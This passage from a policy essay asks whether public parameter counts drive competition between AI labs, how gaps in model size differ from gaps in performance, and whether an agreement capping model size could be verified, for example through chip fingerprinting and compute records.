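Transparency doesn't always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can stop permanently but don't fully trust each other to stop. If trust is very low, both race until disaster. If trust is moderate, faster monitoring can at first make things worse, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first. Stopping together becomes stable again only when monitoring is fast enough.

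### Have size announcements changed anyone's behaviour?

The strongest evidence that knowledge of model size affects the AI race is probably what happened after GPT-3. By the end of 2021, other developers had announced several larger models. Jurassic-1 had 178 billion parameters, less than 2% more than GPT-3, which looks like an attempt to beat the published number. In June 2021, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced Wu Dao 2.0 with 1.75 trillion parameters, exactly ten times GPT-3's count.

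But these developers also had other reasons to build large models. GPT-3 performed impressively, and Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, also published in 2020, implied that most additional compute should go toward making models larger. The timing therefore doesn't show how much the published parameter count influenced their decisions.

Knowledge of model size seems to have had limited influence on the AI race. When a figure of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4 leaked in 2023, leading developers didn't rush to match it, and as far as outsiders can tell, their next models were mostly smaller.

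Musk's posts are the clearest recent sign that a lab leader sees size as part of the competition. In April 2026, he listed the models xAI was training, the largest with 10 trillion parameters, and added, "Some catching up to do." But xAI was already training these models, so the post doesn't show that xAI started them because it had learned the size of a rival's model. It also doesn't show that xAI reduced its safety work to train them faster.

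There is no good evidence on whether SpaceX's promise of "multiple trillions of parameters" attracted investors. People who bought SpaceX shares were also investing in the company's rockets and satellites and in Musk's future plans, so the share price can't be used to isolate the effect of one phrase.

Reactions to Chinese open-weight models have mostly concerned price and performance. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value on 27 January 2025, after DeepSeek's R1 became widely known. Investors worried that good AI might need fewer chips, which is nearly the opposite of alarm about a large model. President Trump called DeepSeek's release a wake-up call for American industry. Sam Altman praised what R1 could do for its price and said OpenAI would bring some releases forward.

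Altman's statement is better evidence of competitive pressure than anything Musk has said about parameters, because in it Altman announced a change of plan in response to a rival, but it doesn't show that OpenAI cut any safety tests. R1's size, 671 billion parameters, was also public, but he was reacting to its performance and price.

Kimi K3's reported 2.8 trillion parameters attracted attention in July 2026, but Min Choi also stressed running costs when comparing the model with Grok 4.5, and Musk's claim to lead was about test results.

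Officials seem to rely more on compute than on parameter counts. When the Biden administration drew up export controls on model weights in January 2025, it set the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations. The Trump administration withdrew the rule before companies had to comply.

There seems to be no documented case of a lab cutting safety work, or a government changing its policy, because it learned a rival's parameter count. Such cases might exist undocumented, since labs rarely publish how they make these decisions. Good evidence would be internal records from before and after an announcement, showing that managers shortened a test or approved a larger training run because of the number. Without such records, it is hard to separate the effect of a model's size from the effects of its performance, its price and the excitement around its release.

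### Size gaps and performance lags

Comparing labs by model size can lead to very different conclusions than comparing them by performance. GPT-4, released in March 2023, reportedly had 1.8 trillion parameters. Open-weight models seem to have passed that size only with Kimi K3 in July 2026, 40 months later. But Mistral Large 2, an open-weight model with 123 billion parameters, scored higher than the original GPT-4 when it came out in July 2024, so the lag in performance was at most 16 months.

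Size can also make a country look further ahead than it is. Epoch AI estimated around the end of 2025 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, and that open-weight models of any nationality trailed the best models by about three months. Mozilla's more recent estimate for open-weight models is about four months. But comparing stated sizes alone could suggest that China leads, because the Chinese model Kimi K3 is larger than Grok 4.6, the largest American model whose developer has stated its size.

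These lags have the same weaknesses as the tests used to measure them and don't include any lead that a lab has kept internal, but they are far better evidence of who is ahead than parameter counts are.

Better evidence isn't necessarily calming, though. A lag of three or four months means the competitors are close, and close rivals have the most reason to cut corners when capabilities are public and the race is decisive. An American official who learns that China isn't ahead might feel relieved or conclude that the United States must not slow down at all.

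### Could an agreement limit model size?

Several lab leaders say they would slow down if their rivals did. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if all his competitors joined it. Amodei said he would prefer this too, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*).

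The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 addresses enforcement. Its more than 1,300 signatories, whom the title describes as employees of frontier AI companies, urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. In his September essay, Amodei asked for embedded evaluators, coordination between companies and international cooperation. Neither proposal is known to rely on a parameter limit. Both aim to control how fast AI becomes more capable, so inspectors would need to know what labs' internal models can do and how fast they are improving.

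Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* reports that critics of government intervention warn it could mainly protect established firms and their profits. That objection would also apply to a limit on model size.

A parameter limit would be easy for inspectors to check, but a lab could obey it and still make its models much more capable.

The simplest way to keep improving models under a parameter limit would be to train them for longer. According to Hoffmann and colleagues' formula with the corrected constants, training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion lowers its loss from about 1.97 to 1.93. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, reaching that loss would take a model of about 175 billion parameters. The real gain may be somewhat smaller, since Sardana and colleagues found the formula too optimistic about very long training, but a limit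 of 70 billion parameters wouldn't stop progress.

A limit on total parameters would also let the lab use more of them for each token. A model as large as Mistral Large 4 that used all its parameters for every token, instead of about 5%, would probably perform better. A limit on active parameters would still let the lab increase the total by adding more experts.

Labs could also use reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better harnesses to improve a model without enlarging it. Or they could split a task among several models, each below the limit. The agreement would then need a rule for when cooperating models count as one.

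Research on verification has concentrated on chips and training runs rather than model size. Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights they are training. The developer would keep a record of each run, and inspectors would check a sample of chips to see whether the declared runs account for the fingerprints. Other inspectors would track where the chips are, so that the developer couldn't train a model on undeclared ones.

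Inspectors in such a system could use a model's declared parameter count and amount of training text to estimate its training compute, then compare that estimate with the chips' records. A large mismatch might reveal a false declaration or an undeclared training run. The lab could give inspectors the parameter count in confidence, without disclosing it to rivals.

Compute limits have loopholes too, since better algorithms let a lab train a more capable model with the same number of operations. An agreement to limit how fast capabilities advance would therefore also need tests of the models themselves, including unreleased ones.

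Some agreements would also require rivals to know how far apart they are. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the lagging state agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for leading are high, whether such a pact can prevent a race depends on how far ahead the leader is. Negotiators who judged this by parameter counts could easily offer the wrong terms or even disagree about which side was ahead.
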